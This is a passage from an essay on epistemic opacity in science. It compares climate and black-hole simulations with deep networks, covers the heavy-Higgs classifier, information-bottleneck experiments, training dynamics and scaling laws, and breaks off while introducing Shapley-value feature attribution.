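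An older diagnosis relied on physical reasoning. In 1995 Gleckler and colleagues used 15 models to calculate how much heat the oceans would carry. In some, the heat flowed north across much of the Southern Hemisphere, which is the wrong direction. They suspected the models' treatment of clouds. When they substituted a cloud effect derived from observations, the heat flowed in the right direction.

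Lenhard and Winsberg took their evidence from projects that compare many models. The first large one began in 1989 with 31 groups and, according to a later review, revealed errors that it could not explain. O'Loughlin points out that these models differed in many ways, and that knowledge of how each one worked was scattered among the people who had built it. Ten years before the project began, the climatologist Stephen Schneider had proposed as a "first law of climate modeling" that modellers should change only one thing at a time. A comparison of separately built models cannot follow that rule, so the failure to explain the errors may be due more to the comparison than to any single model.

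A sceptic could still reply that the 300 runs showed only that the cloud parts caused the error in combination with everything else, not how much of the error was due to them. O'Loughlin suspects that no diagnosis would ever satisfy this demand. The XOR network shows why that need not be a sign of opacity. Switching on the first input raises the output from 0 to 1 if the second input is off, but lowers it from 1 to 0 if the second is on. Because the first input's contribution depends on the second, any fixed percentage would be a convention, and even someone who knew everything about the network could not give a "true" share. Analytic understanding in the strictest sense may be unattainable for climate models for the same reason.

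Modellers still have, to varying degrees, a more modest kind of understanding. O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), including Richard Neale of the centre that made the 300 runs, call it component-level understanding in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*. They say scientists can often name the likely cause of an error, but grant that interactions between modules limit this. For instance, scientists find it hard to explain why a model does or doesn't produce the Madden–Julian oscillation, a large pattern of tropical rain and wind that travels slowly eastward. *Fixing High-ECS Models* (2022) considers state-of-the-art models that overestimate climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after a doubling of carbon dioxide, and asks whether scientists can find the cause and repair them piece by piece if Lenhard and Winsberg are right.

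### A black hole that no simulation fits

Astronomy provides the clearest current example of a failure that scientists cannot trace. The Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes, has produced images of two supermassive black holes, including Sagittarius A* at the centre of our galaxy. To learn about the physical properties of Sagittarius A*, astronomers compare the observations with simulations of hot, magnetised gas in strong gravity. Each simulation assumes particular properties, such as how fast the black hole spins and how the gas flows in.

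*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) describes how the collaboration tested these simulations in 2022. The collaboration identified eleven facts about the source that a model should reproduce. Five came from the telescope's data, such as the size of the source and the shape of the ring in the image. Four came from other observations, such as the brightness at other wavelengths. The last two concerned how much the source varies over time.

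None of the standard models passed all eleven tests. Two of the models would have passed in every version of the simulation if the two tests of variability had been left out. The collaboration also tried models that dropped one or more of the standard assumptions. In some of these, winds from nearby stars supplied the gas, and in others the disk of gas was tilted relative to the black hole's spin. Six of these models passed every test at first, but each failed at least one when the researchers repeated the analysis with longer runs.

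Doboszewski and Elder point out that a model can fail without being opaque. They call these simulations opaque because the scientists cannot tell which features cause the failures. The collaboration thought the models probably leave out some of the physics, but it could not rule out that it had measured or applied one of the eleven constraints wrongly, or that the simulations predict one of them badly for numerical reasons. Scientists also need to know the properties of the source to check the simulations, but they use the simulations to infer those properties. This problem does not arise for the other black hole, in the galaxy M87, because a clear class of models reproduces its observed properties.

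Doboszewski and Elder call this opacity "problematic" and "quite worrisome", although they argue that many opaque methods are harmless. An opaque method can be harmless if scientists have independent evidence that its results are right. Here scientists know the results are wrong somewhere, but the opacity prevents them from seeing what to change. This problem does not affect the image of the ring, because the imaging methods do not use these simulations. Conclusions about the physics of the black hole do depend on them, as does any machine-learning method trained on their output.

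The collaboration has named several effects that might reduce the simulated variability, including the cooling of electrons. If the variability were 30 percent lower, many models in one family would agree with the data.

It is debatable how much of this counts as opacity of the simulations. Astronomers do not know exactly how each assumption affects the simulated variability, but they would learn more from further runs that change one assumption at a time. They also do not know what the gas around Sagittarius A* is really like. They would still not know this even if they understood the code perfectly, and a theorist working with pencil and paper would face the same problem.

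### Practical obstacles and others

Beisbart (2021) considers the definitions of opacity by Humphreys and by Durán and Formanek too narrow, because they concentrate on computations that are too long to check. Beisbart instead calls a method opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its results arise. This covers both the length of a computation and the failure to understand it. We can then ask whether more work would remove each difficulty.

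Most of the difficulties in understanding simulations at ATLAS and in climate science are practical. The code is long and poorly documented, expertise is scattered, and computer time is expensive. Scientists have made progress on each of these problems when they had the staff and the money, but they are unlikely to eliminate them, because programmers keep adding code while others are still trying to understand what is there.

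The mathematical obstacle is harder to classify. For the rule with r, a single slope explains behavior that thousands of runs would show but not explain. Nobody has found anything comparable for the equations of a storm, and there may be nothing to find. In that case a person could follow any part of the computation, and an intelligence like Laplace's demon could follow all of it, but neither could work out the outcome without going through the whole computation.

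Ignorance about the thing being simulated is separate from the practical obstacles to reading a program. The demon could calculate how the variability of every simulated black hole depends on every assumption and still not know whether the telescopes had measured the real one correctly. It would need better observations of Sagittarius A* to find out.

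## What is opaque in deep learning that is not opaque in a simulation?

The astronomers who simulate Sagittarius A* cannot tell which assumptions make their models fail, but they know what they assumed, because they wrote it into the program. Simulations generally start from concepts of the thing they model and produce data that scientists can compare with observations. A neural network starts from data, and training adjusts its weights until the outputs are good enough. Nobody decides what a particular weight stands for, so scientists who want to learn about the world from the network have to work out afterwards how the network relates to it.

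The contrast is not absolute. Physicists who give a network a list of particle momenta have already interpreted a detector's electrical signals as particle tracks. Simulations, including the one at ATLAS, also contain curves that scientists fitted to measurements, but someone chose the form of each curve and knows which physical quantity it describes.

### Searching for a heavy Higgs boson

In *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning*, Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson (2014) tested whether deep networks, then new to particle physics, could pick out rare events better than older methods. Their networks are tiny by today's standards, but the experiment is still useful because it used both a simulation and a network.

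Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider found a Higgs boson in 2012, with a mass of about 125 GeV (a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass). Baldi and colleagues looked for hypothetical heavier Higgs bosons. In the signal process, two gluons fuse into a neutral Higgs boson of 425 GeV. It decays into a W boson and a charged Higgs boson of 325 GeV, which decays into a second W boson and the known Higgs boson. The known Higgs boson decays into two bottom quarks. In the background process, two top quarks each decay into a W boson and a bottom quark. Both processes end with two W bosons and two bottom quarks, so physicists cannot distinguish them by the kinds of particles present.

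None of the events came from a real collision. The researchers generated 11 million of them with simulation programs, including PYTHIA, after choosing the masses of the heavy particles. They described each event by 21 low-level features, such as the momentum of each visible particle, and by seven high-level features that physicists construct from these. The high-level features are reconstructed masses. If a particle decays into two others with energies E₁ and E₂ and momenta **p**₁ and **p**₂, then, in units where the speed of light is 1, its mass m obeys

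m² = (E₁ + E₂)² − |**p**₁ + **p**₂|².

Suppose a particle decays into two very light particles that carry 62.5 GeV each. If they fly apart in opposite directions, their momenta cancel and the original particle had a mass of 125 GeV. If they fly off at right angles, its mass was only about 88 GeV. The energies are the same in both cases, so calculating the mass requires combining them with the directions in the right way.

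The deep network had 300 units in each hidden layer. Baldi and colleagues chose its design using 2.6 million training events and tested it on 500,000 new ones. They compared it with a network that had a single hidden layer and with boosted decision trees, a method that combines many small flowcharts, building later ones with more weight on the events that earlier ones got wrong. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a random signal event above a random background event, so guessing would score 0.5.

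| Method | 21 low-level features | 7 high-level features | All 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| One hidden layer | 0.733 | 0.777 | 0.816 |
| Deep network | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.885 |

The older methods did much better when they were given the masses that physicists had worked out. The deep network gained almost nothing from the masses, which Baldi and colleagues took as a sign that it was discovering the insight behind them by itself. It also scored higher with the 21 low-level features than with the seven masses, so the masses must leave out something useful. The deep network's advantage does not come from having more parameters, because a network with one hidden layer and slightly more parameters (300,001 against 279,901) scored only 0.790 on the low-level features.

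For a sample of 100 signal and 1,000 background events, the deep network using all features raised the expected significance from 3.7 to 5.0 standard deviations. Particle physicists conventionally require 5 standard deviations before they announce a discovery.

Baldi and colleagues set the deep network to reject 90 percent of the background and examined the events it accepted. A shallow network given only the masses mostly accepted events close to the values expected for the heavy particles. The deep network accepted those too, but it also kept signal events from the region where background dominates. The researchers thought it had probably found additional ways to separate signal from background there, but they did not identify them.

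The evidence that the network reconstructed the masses is indirect, because quantities that merely correlate with the masses might have worked as well. Baldi and colleagues also trained separate networks that calculated the seven masses quite accurately from the low-level features. This shows that such a network can represent the masses, but not that the classifier did. Depth helped less in a second test, with hypothetical supersymmetric particles, where too much information escapes the detector for anyone to reconstruct the masses. The best deep network raised the score on low-level features only from 0.867 to 0.876 in that test.

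### Complexity and self-adjustment

Boge and Grünke use the heavy-Higgs network to distinguish opacity that comes from complexity from opacity that comes from the method. They count five hidden layers of 300 units, so a signal can take 300⁵, or about 2.4 trillion, different paths through them. The number of parameters that Baldi and colleagues report fits four hidden layers, which would leave 8.1 billion paths. A person tracing one path per second would need about 257 years for the smaller number and 77,000 years for the larger. This complexity is much the same obstacle as with the ATLAS simulation.

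The opacity that comes from the method depends on who makes the adjustments. Scientists tune the free parameters of a simulation themselves, repeatedly, until it works. In deep learning, they write a procedure that does the tuning. Baldi and colleagues' procedure updated the weights after every 100 events and went through the training data between 200 and 1,000 times. With 2.6 million events, this makes between 5 and 26 million updates, each of which can shift every one of the 279,901 parameters. Boge and Grünke argue that nobody can work back from the final weights to these steps, and that there are no records of the steps to consult because no researcher directed them.

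The point about records is too strong. A programmer can save the weights as often as storage allows, or repeat the run exactly. But the records would not include a reason for each change that refers to physics. A physicist who sets a parameter in a simulation can usually say why, even if the reason is only that the old value gave too many jets. A weight is changed only because the change is expected to lower the loss on the latest batch.

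Scientists also probably don't need the whole history. Baldi and colleagues trained each network five times, starting from different random weights, and the deep network's scores on the low-level features had a standard deviation of only 0.001. If different starting weights lead to almost the same performance, how one particular weight got its value probably explains little about why the network works.

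The machine's independence has limits too. People chose the number of layers, the step size and the stopping conditions for training, and they decided which events counted as signal. This is why Boge and Grünke speak of partial or quasi-autonomy.

### How it learned and what it learned

Learning opacity means not understanding how training turned data into the final weights. What-opacity means not knowing which features of the data a network has learned to use. The heavy-Higgs network is an example of what-opacity because its extra ability comes from something in the low-level features that the seven masses do not capture, and nobody has said what that is.

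Boge considers this second dimension unique to AI. Users of a complex simulation, like users of AI, may not know how the system works in detail or what happened in a particular run. But users of AI also do not know what information the system extracts from the data.

What-opacity is a separate dimension only if it does not reduce to learning opacity. Two kinds of opacity count as independent if researchers can address them with separate sets of variables that refer to different features of the process. Together, two studies meet this criterion. One tracked how much information the hidden layers carried during training, an analysis that did not depend on what the inputs represented. The other removed physical quantities from collision data and measured how far a classifier's performance fell, without examining how the network had changed during training.

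In the simpler case of the XOR network, someone could watch the weight on h2 move from −1 towards −2 and explain every step by the slope of the loss without noticing that h2 is active only when both inputs are on. It is also possible to know exactly what h2 detects without the training log.

However, the criterion does not show that opacity about how a network learned is fully independent of opacity about what it learned. If Laplace's demon followed every step of training, it would have the final weights and could experiment on them to find out which features the network uses. Knowing what the network learned would not reveal how it learned, because many different training runs can end in the same learned function. In practice, everyone's knowledge is partial, and for people with partial knowledge the two kinds of opacity are independent.

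Simulations can have something like what-opacity too, though not in their rules. A forecaster may not know which feature of the morning's weather made a simulated storm turn north, just as a physicist may not know which feature of an event made a network label it a Higgs boson. The argument that simulations have no what-opacity is that programmers put into the code everything that leads from the initial values to the result, so the initial values contain no hidden insight for the program to extract. This is right about the rules. The forecaster can look up what the program does with air pressure, because somebody wrote that part and meant something by it, while the physicist has nothing similar to look up for the network's hidden units.

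### Features without names

Humphreys defined epistemic opacity with simulations in mind and later proposed another notion, "representational opacity", for deep networks. This notion covers both how a network builds its model and the content of that model, according to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti 2026).

When a model is built, networks now construct the features that experts used to choose. A psychiatrist who wants to classify brain scans might decide to measure the thickness of the cortex, and colleagues can judge that decision by the standards of psychiatry. If a network constructs its own features from the pixels, it is hard to find out how it arrived at them, and harder still to find out whether a psychiatrist would approve.

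The content is hard to interpret because it is implicit and distributed. A reader has to transform implicit content to find out what it refers to, and often nobody knows which transformation to use. The content is distributed because many units together represent one feature, and each unit helps represent many features. In a traditional scientific model, by contrast, most elements stand for one thing each, as the variable for temperature does in the coffee program.

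A small change to the XOR network produces both difficulties. Add a second hidden layer with two units, and let the output depend only on these:

u = h1 + h2

v = h1 + 2·h2

y = 4u − 3v

The outputs are the same as before. For the input (1, 1), u is 3 and v is 4, so y is 0. For (1, 0), u and v are both 1, so y is 1. But no unit in the new layer corresponds to h2, and a reader has to subtract u from v to recover it. A person would soon think of trying that with two units, but a layer of 300 units has 44,850 pairs to subtract, and the informative combination might involve dozens of units with fractional weights.

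More radically, Humphreys proposes that the right transformation might produce something for which people have no concept. A network's representations may pick out aspects of reality "to which humans are not accustomed, and perhaps not even able to interpret". This goes beyond what-opacity, which can involve familiar features. Any particle physicist who found the masses in the heavy-Higgs test, for example, would recognize them. It is hard to establish whether any network has found a feature that people could never grasp, because a failure to interpret a feature so far is not evidence that nobody ever will.

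Humphreys feared that such systems would push people out of the centre of science. Ratti answers that representational opacity matters only for some scientific goals. Cancer researchers who want to explain a tumour's mechanism have to match the parts of a model with genes, proteins and processes, which they cannot do with a large network. If they only want to sort tumours into types, they can compare the network's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements. Ratti adds that people still define the problem, select the data and decide what counts as success, for instance whether missing a tumour is worse than raising a false alarm.

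These are good reasons to think that people keep some control over the research, but they do not undermine Humphreys's observation about the content of the network. Someone can choose the data, set the penalties and verify the classes without knowing what the hidden units represent. Ratti also concedes that the tool influences the goals, because biologists who adopt networks may shift from explaining diseases to classifying them.

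### Which property is to blame?

Writers on deep learning have blamed its opacity on at least five properties of the networks:

- size, or the number of parameters;
- continuity, the use of quantities that vary smoothly;
- nonlinearity, as in the function max(0, z);
- instrumentality, the use of parameters to which nobody has assigned a meaning;
- incrementality, or training on small batches of data, one after another.

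We can test whether one of these is enough to cause opacity by adding it to a model that is easy to follow and seeing whether the model is still easy to follow. The answer may differ for learning opacity and for inference opacity, which is not understanding why a trained network gives a particular output for a particular input.

Continuity does not make a model opaque. A taxi fare that rises smoothly with distance is easy to understand. Nonlinearity by itself does not make a model opaque either. No weighted sum can compute XOR, but a decision tree for it is easy to follow: if the first switch is on, answer 1 only when the second is off, and if the first is off, answer 1 only when the second is on.

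Size, however, is enough to cause inference opacity. A decision tree with a million branches contains only simple questions, but an answer may depend on more of them than a person can keep in mind. Size need not cause learning opacity. In many simple models, each number is a summary of the whole data set that anyone can recalculate, such as the share of patients with a fever who turned out to have flu.

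Incrementality has the opposite effect. Consider a model with one parameter, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each example it receives. If the examples are 1 and then 0, the parameter moves to 0.5 and ends at 0.25. If they are 0 and then 1, it stays at 0 and ends at 0.5. The data alone therefore do not determine the parameter's final value, because it also depends on their order. The model is still trivial to use. Some incremental procedures guarantee the same result in any order, but the usual training of deep networks does not.

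Instrumentality is the difficult case. A decision tree remains readable even if it asks about body mass index (weight divided by the square of height), which no scale measures directly. But somebody defined body mass index for a purpose, whereas a hidden unit is more like a formula that a machine produced and no one has yet interpreted. h2 is such a formula if training produced it, and a reader can work out its role from four rows of arithmetic. Where the formulas are short, then, people seem able to overcome a lack of assigned meaning.

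This suggests that size causes inference opacity and incrementality causes learning opacity, with no need for anything peculiar to deep networks. Boge objects that even in rather small networks it is not clear at first what the individual units do, but in a small network a reader can find out. A better counterexample to the idea that small models are always clear is the rule that replaces x with 3.9x(1 − x). It has a single parameter, but after a hundred repetitions nobody can explain the result except by going through all the steps. Size therefore has to include the length of the computation as well as the number of parameters.

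Testing the properties one at a time can also miss their combined effects. Instrumentality, for example, might cause opacity only in combination with size. A comparison with simulations supports this. The ATLAS simulation has about a million lines of code, while the heavy-Higgs network has fewer than 300,000 parameters, so the simulation is not smaller in any obvious sense. Yet physicists can say what a given module of the simulation is about, because they built it from a physical model. If size alone explained everything people do not know about the network, they should understand the simulation even less. What-opacity arises when a system is large and nobody gave its parts a meaning.

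That combination also occurs outside deep networks. A large collection of decision trees, for example, can rely on patterns in the data that no one has recognised. The distinction is between systems whose rules people wrote and systems whose rules were fitted to data, and the second group includes older statistical methods with many parameters as well as deep learning.

### The comparison with instruments

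Boge and Grünke also find opacity from the method in ordinary scientific equipment. In 2014 engineers added a new innermost layer of pixels to the ATLAS detector. Physicists needed to know exactly how much material it contained and where, because particles interact with the material on their way out. They compared data from 2015 with simulated collisions and located the points where photons had turned into pairs of particles and where composite particles had struck the material. They used these points to build a picture of the layer detailed enough to show small capacitors on the surface of the pixel modules. This allowed them to reconstruct particle tracks with less uncertainty.

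Physicists had to study their detector much as they now have to study their networks. Boge and Grünke conclude that the opacity of machine learning methods is a continuation of a kind of opacity scientists already knew. Boge later adds that even manufacturers know only up to a point how their instruments behave, and that combining a few parts from different makers can create new uncertainties. Much of what manufacturers know comes from measurement and practical experience, as does much of what programmers know about training networks.

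The comparison works well for learning opacity, because a physicist can use a detector or a training procedure without knowing everything that happens inside it, and tests reduce the uncertainty in both cases. It works less well for what-opacity. The capacitors appeared in the picture because engineers had put them there, and someone with the construction plans could have identified them. A network's plan shows its layers and units, but not the features that training has produced in them.

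Boge and Grünke do allow for one peculiarity, which is that physicists can ask a colleague what intuition led to a discovery but cannot ask the machine. This is certainly true of the heavy-Higgs classifier, which outputs only a number. Systems that produce language can answer such a question, but a fluent answer may not describe the calculation that produced the result.

Unlike in a simulation, no one has stated what a deep learning system uses, so people must discover it after training. This was unusually easy in the heavy-Higgs test, because the physicists had chosen the masses themselves and knew from the simulated decays which combinations of particles to examine. They would not have that knowledge to start from if a network flagged an unexpected pattern in real collisions.

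## Can we come to understand how a network learned what it did?

*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) finds nothing opaque about how people train machine learning models, and students in a first course often write the training procedure themselves. But someone can know how to write gradient descent and still not know why one training run produces a good network while another fails. This lack of understanding is learning opacity, and philosophers disagree about how far researchers can reduce it.

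### Tracking information through the layers

Boge and Grünke are optimistic, largely because of an experiment by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. It tracked how much each layer "knew" about the input and about the right answer as training went on, using a quantity called mutual information. The mutual information of V and W is the number of bits that one of them reveals about the other on average:

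I(V; W) = Σ p(v, w) · log₂ [p(v, w) / (p(v) · p(w))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values and p stands for probability. In the XOR network, four equally likely inputs make 2 bits. The hidden units respond identically to (1, 0) and (0, 1) but differently to each of the other two inputs, so they carry 1.5 bits about the input and the full 1 bit about the answer. The missing half bit is which of the two switches is on, and the answer doesn't depend on that.

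Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained networks with up to seven hidden layers to answer yes or no to each of 4,096 patterns. Each pattern consisted of 12 points on a sphere, each on or off. They repeated the training from 50 random starting points. They reported that the layers gained information about the answer during a short fitting phase, then lost information about the input during a much longer compression phase, as if the network first learned to answer correctly and then discarded information irrelevant to the answer. Boge and Grünke call this "an impressive insight", but warn that it is not a general result about deep learning.

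*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiment with the original code and found both phases. The original networks used tanh, an S-shaped activation function that levels off at −1 and 1. When the researchers replaced tanh with max(0, z), the compression phase disappeared and the information about the input kept rising. Larger networks that learned to read handwritten digits showed the same difference.

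We can see why by considering a single hidden unit that multiplies a random number x by a weight and applies tanh. To calculate the information, researchers sort the unit's outputs into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. While the weight is small, the outputs fall into a few bins near zero. As the weight grows, they spread over more bins, and knowing the bin tells us more about x. Once the weight is very large, almost every output lies in one of the two end bins, so knowing the bin tells us little more than whether x was positive, which is about 1 bit. The positive outputs of max(0, z) never level off, so they keep spreading as the weight grows.

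The measured loss of information comes partly from the bins researchers use to measure it. The network itself has no bins, and a tanh unit's exact output would still identify x, however large the weight. Binning does not explain all compression, though, because compression also occurs in some networks whose units take so few values that researchers can calculate the information exactly.

Saxe and colleagues also tested whether compression explains why networks do well on new cases. Some networks did well without compressing, and others compressed but did not do well. Compression appeared just as well when every training step used all the data, which counts against some researchers' view that it comes from the random fluctuations of training on small batches. Networks given some irrelevant inputs did discard information about them, but did so while learning from the relevant inputs, not in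 a later phase.

Boge and Grünke's example is therefore weaker than they thought. Still, the one-unit model does explain something that happens during training, and it correctly predicts which activation functions will produce compression.

Even a perfect measurement of information would leave out a lot, because the amounts can be the same for two networks that have learned to do a task in different ways. The other XOR solution, with hidden units max(0, x1 − x2) and max(0, x2 − x1), also carries 1.5 bits about the input and 1 bit about the answer. But it discards different information, namely whether two matching switches are both on or both off.

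### Training as a complex system

In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) are much more pessimistic. They compare training with complex systems in nature, such as populations of animals. The weights are the state of the system, the update rule changes that state, and the training data are the environment. Researchers have full access to all of these, so Stein and Raidl attribute the opacity to the dynamics, specifically to feedback and to sensitivity to the initial weights and the data.

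The rule that replaces x with 4x(1 − x) is sensitive to its starting point. After ten steps, starting at 0.51 gives 0.53, while starting at 0.52 gives 0.996. Scientists who study a natural system this sensitive can't measure its starting point exactly, so when a prediction fails, they may not know whether the error came from the model or the measurement. Programmers know every starting weight in a network. According to Stein and Raidl, the programmers' difficulty is that they can't foresee what a method of choosing those weights will do. In a 2015 experiment by Kaiming He and colleagues, a network learned when its random starting weights came from a bell curve of one width but not when they came from a bell curve of another.

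The signal in a network stays about the same size from layer to layer if the typical size of the starting weights is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to each unit. Suppose each unit adds up 100 inputs of typical size 1, with random weights of typical size 0.1. Positive and negative terms partly cancel, so the sum has a typical size of 0.1 × √100 = 1, the same as the inputs. Doubling the weights would double the signal at every layer (ignoring the activation function), making it about a million times too large after 20 layers, and halving them would make it about a million times too small. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) describes the 1/√n rule as easy to derive.

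Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested a much smaller change than a different method of choosing all the weights. They trained two copies of a network on the same data in the same order, with all randomness removed, and altered one copy slightly. Changing a single weight was enough to make the copies diverge early in training, but not later. Unlike in textbook chaos, the distance between the copies did not grow exponentially.

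To check whether two copies had separated, Kwok and colleagues moved in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measured how far the loss rose on the way. But the loss can rise even between two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units, as the XOR network shows. If we swap its two hidden units, the outputs stay the same and the loss is still zero. Yet a network with the average of the two sets of weights outputs 0, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 where the answers are 0, 1, 1 and 0, a loss of about 1.7. Kwok and colleagues therefore also measured the rise after reordering the units to match, and compared what the hidden layers represented. They had trained the networks to similar levels of performance, so separating did not mean that a copy performed worse.

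Feedback arises because each weight's update depends on the slope of the loss, which depends on all the other weights. Suppose the hidden units of the XOR network are already correct and the output is a·h1 + c·h2, with a = 0.5 and c = −1. The input (1, 1) gives 2a + c = 0, which is correct, so c doesn't change. But a is too small for the inputs with one switch on, so with a learning rate of 0.5 it rises to 0.75. The input (1, 1) now gives 0.5 instead of 0, so c has to fall. The changes in c therefore can't be explained without following a.

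In nature, such feedback often prevents scientists from finding a formula for the behaviour of the individual parts, so they simulate it. Machine learning researchers can run the training, but Stein and Raidl argue that these researchers have no workable theory of individual weights in realistic networks and must generalise from experiments. Those experiments often favour the result the researchers hoped for, or rely on statistical tests whose assumptions rarely hold, and some findings have failed to replicate. These are serious problems, but better experiments would reduce them.

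Nor does feedback always rule out a formula. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and two co-authors solved the training of certain deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no activation function. The smallest example has two weights in a row, so that its output is a·b·x, and the target is s·x. If the weights start out equal and training takes tiny steps to reduce ½(s − ab)², their product u = ab obeys

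du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Each weight multiplies the other's update, so u hardly moves while both are small, then rises quickly and levels off at s. Starting at 0.001, u reaches half of s at time 3.5 if s is 1, but only at time 13 if s is 0.2. Deep linear networks therefore learn strong patterns before weak ones. According to Simon and colleagues, ordinary networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones in much the same way. Someone who knows the equation can predict how training will go without running it, as Feynman's standard of insight requires.

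Networks are sensitive to the order of their training data as well as to the data themselves. In a 2009 experiment, how well a network classified new shapes depended on whether it had first practised on regular ones, such as squares and circles, and for how long. In 2017 Koh and Liang flipped a network's answers for 16 of 30 test images by making an invisible change to one training image. Stein and Raidl conclude that even experts often can't predict the effect of the data by looking at them. They also suspect that an explanation of training on one data set may fail on another, but they know of no study that has tested this.

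The example with the altered image is less discouraging than it seems, because Koh and Liang could calculate an effect that people could not see in the picture. They found the damaging change by using the network's gradients to estimate how altering a training image would affect the network's answers.

### Does complexity make the opacity permanent?

Stein and Raidl rightly argue that removing any of these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn. A network insensitive to its data would learn the same thing from any data, and without feedback the weights could not adjust to one another. Random starting weights matter too. If the two hidden units of the XOR network started with identical weights, they would receive identical updates at every step and act as a single unit, which cannot compute XOR.

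If theorists make a network extremely wide and scale its starting weights in a particular way, each weight barely moves during training, and training follows linear equations that they can solve. But Simon and colleagues report that the hidden layers of such a network do not learn new features. Very wide networks do learn features under a different scaling.

Stein and Raidl take these properties to be indispensable and infer that some sources of opacity "may be irreducible". They add that methods for reducing opacity, other than building interpretable algorithms from the outset, might be "a pipe dream". This does not follow, because people can understand a property they cannot remove. Nobody can make the atmosphere less chaotic or predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July. But Paris is warmer in July than in January because the sun is higher and the days are longer, and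 that explanation doesn't require anyone to track the air. Stein and Raidl come close to this reply when they suggest looking for the right level of coarse-graining, which means describing a system by summary quantities instead of its individual parts.

*The Opacity of Descent*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, locates the problem in the minima, the low points of the loss where training ends. Designers can explain why they chose an architecture and a loss function, but they cannot foresee what kind of minimum gradient descent will find, and they understand the features it has learned only afterwards. The paper calls this "essential opacity". XOR shows part of the difficulty. Both solutions have zero loss, so which one training reaches also depends on the starting weights and the path.

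This is a fair description of much current practice, but we can understand something we failed to foresee. Biologists can explain how whales evolved from early land mammals, though no biologist could have predicted it. Learning opacity concerns what happened in a training run, so an explanation found afterwards still reduces it. The word "essential" is also too strong if better mathematics could help designers predict some of what a network will learn. *The Opacity of Descent* itself proposes giving designers more control through scaling rules based on how networks learn features, which would be pointless if nobody could foresee anything about the result.

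### What theorists can predict

Simon and colleagues see complexity as the main obstacle to a theory of training, since "nothing about the learning process is hidden". They consider it "all but hopeless" to follow individual weights in a large network, and look for laws about summary quantities instead.

One such quantity is sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. Sharpness matters because a step of gradient descent can overshoot the minimum. Suppose a single weight w has the loss ½kw², where k is the curvature. A step with learning rate ε replaces w with (1 − εk)w. If ε is 0.1 and k is 19, each step multiplies w by −0.9, so w changes sign but gets closer to zero. If k is 21, each step multiplies w by −1.1, and w moves further from zero. The boundary is k = 2/ε, which is 20 here.

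In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when every step uses all the data, the sharpness of typical networks rises to about 2/ε and stays there, a state called the edge of stability. By the simple calculation, training should soon break down, but it usually continues to make progress. Theorists have since explained that this happens because the loss of a real network is not a perfect parabola. Growing oscillations push the weights towards regions where the loss curves less, and the oscillations then shrink. In 2025 Cohen and colleagues derived equations for the smooth path that remains when the oscillations are averaged out, and these closely match real training runs. Nobody has yet explained why the sharpness of realistic networks rises in the first place. *The Opacity of Descent* cites the edge of stability in its case for opacity, but the phenomenon is now one of the better understood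 parts of training.

Scaling laws are more useful for prediction than for explanation. They relate a network's final loss to its size and the amount of data and computation used to train it. In a simple version, the loss is proportional to D^(−α), where D is the amount of data. If α were 0.1, ten times as much data would cut the loss by about 21 percent. Researchers can measure α on small runs and use it to plan a large one, but they can't yet derive it reliably from the data and the architecture. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) adds that regularities in deep learning typically hold only in closely related settings, whereas the same law of gravity describes both falling objects on Earth and the Moon's orbit.

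Theorists may also be explaining the wrong phenomena. Much of their work concerns puzzles such as grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to do well on new cases long after it has memorised its training data. Jeffares and Van Der Schaar (2025), in *Position: Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, see little evidence that many of the best-known puzzles occur in real applications. A correct explanation of grokking might therefore not help a physicist understand a network that classifies particle collisions.

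None of these theories explains the exact value of a weight. Suppose training leaves the XOR network with a weight of −1.97 on h2. An exact repeat of the run would give −1.97 again without explaining why the weight isn't −1.96, and there may be no explanation shorter than the run itself. But scientists rarely need to know more than why the weight is close to −2, and given the rest of the network, that has a short explanation. The weight has to cancel the 2 that h1 supplies when both switches are on.

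The comparison with the weather is imperfect because a climate scientist studies averages, whereas a physicist uses one particular network. If runs from different starting weights all behave alike, an explanation of what they share also covers that network. The heavy-Higgs networks scored nearly the same, but networks can reach the same score using different features. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that separately trained networks often develop similar internal representations, but add that this finding depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

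A physicist could use a scaling law to estimate how much the heavy-Higgs network would improve with ten times as many events. But the law has no term for mass or momentum, so it would not show which features of the collisions the network had learned to use.

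## Can feature attribution show what a network relies on?

Feature attribution is a more direct way to look for the features a network uses, because it scores each input feature's contribution to a single output. For images, researchers usually display the scores as a heatmap.

### Dividing an output among the inputs

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a game among players who won them together. A player's share, now known as the Shapley value, is the change in the winnings when that player joins, averaged over every order in which the players could join. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the attribution method SHAP on this idea in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treating the features as the players and the network's output as the winnings.

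A network cannot run with a feature missing, so a feature that has not yet joined takes its value from a baseline, such as a blank image or an example from the training data. Let v(S) be the output when the features in the group S have their actual values and all the others have their baseline values. With p features in total, the Shapley value of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

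where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. SHAP usually repeats this for many baselines from the training data and averages the results.

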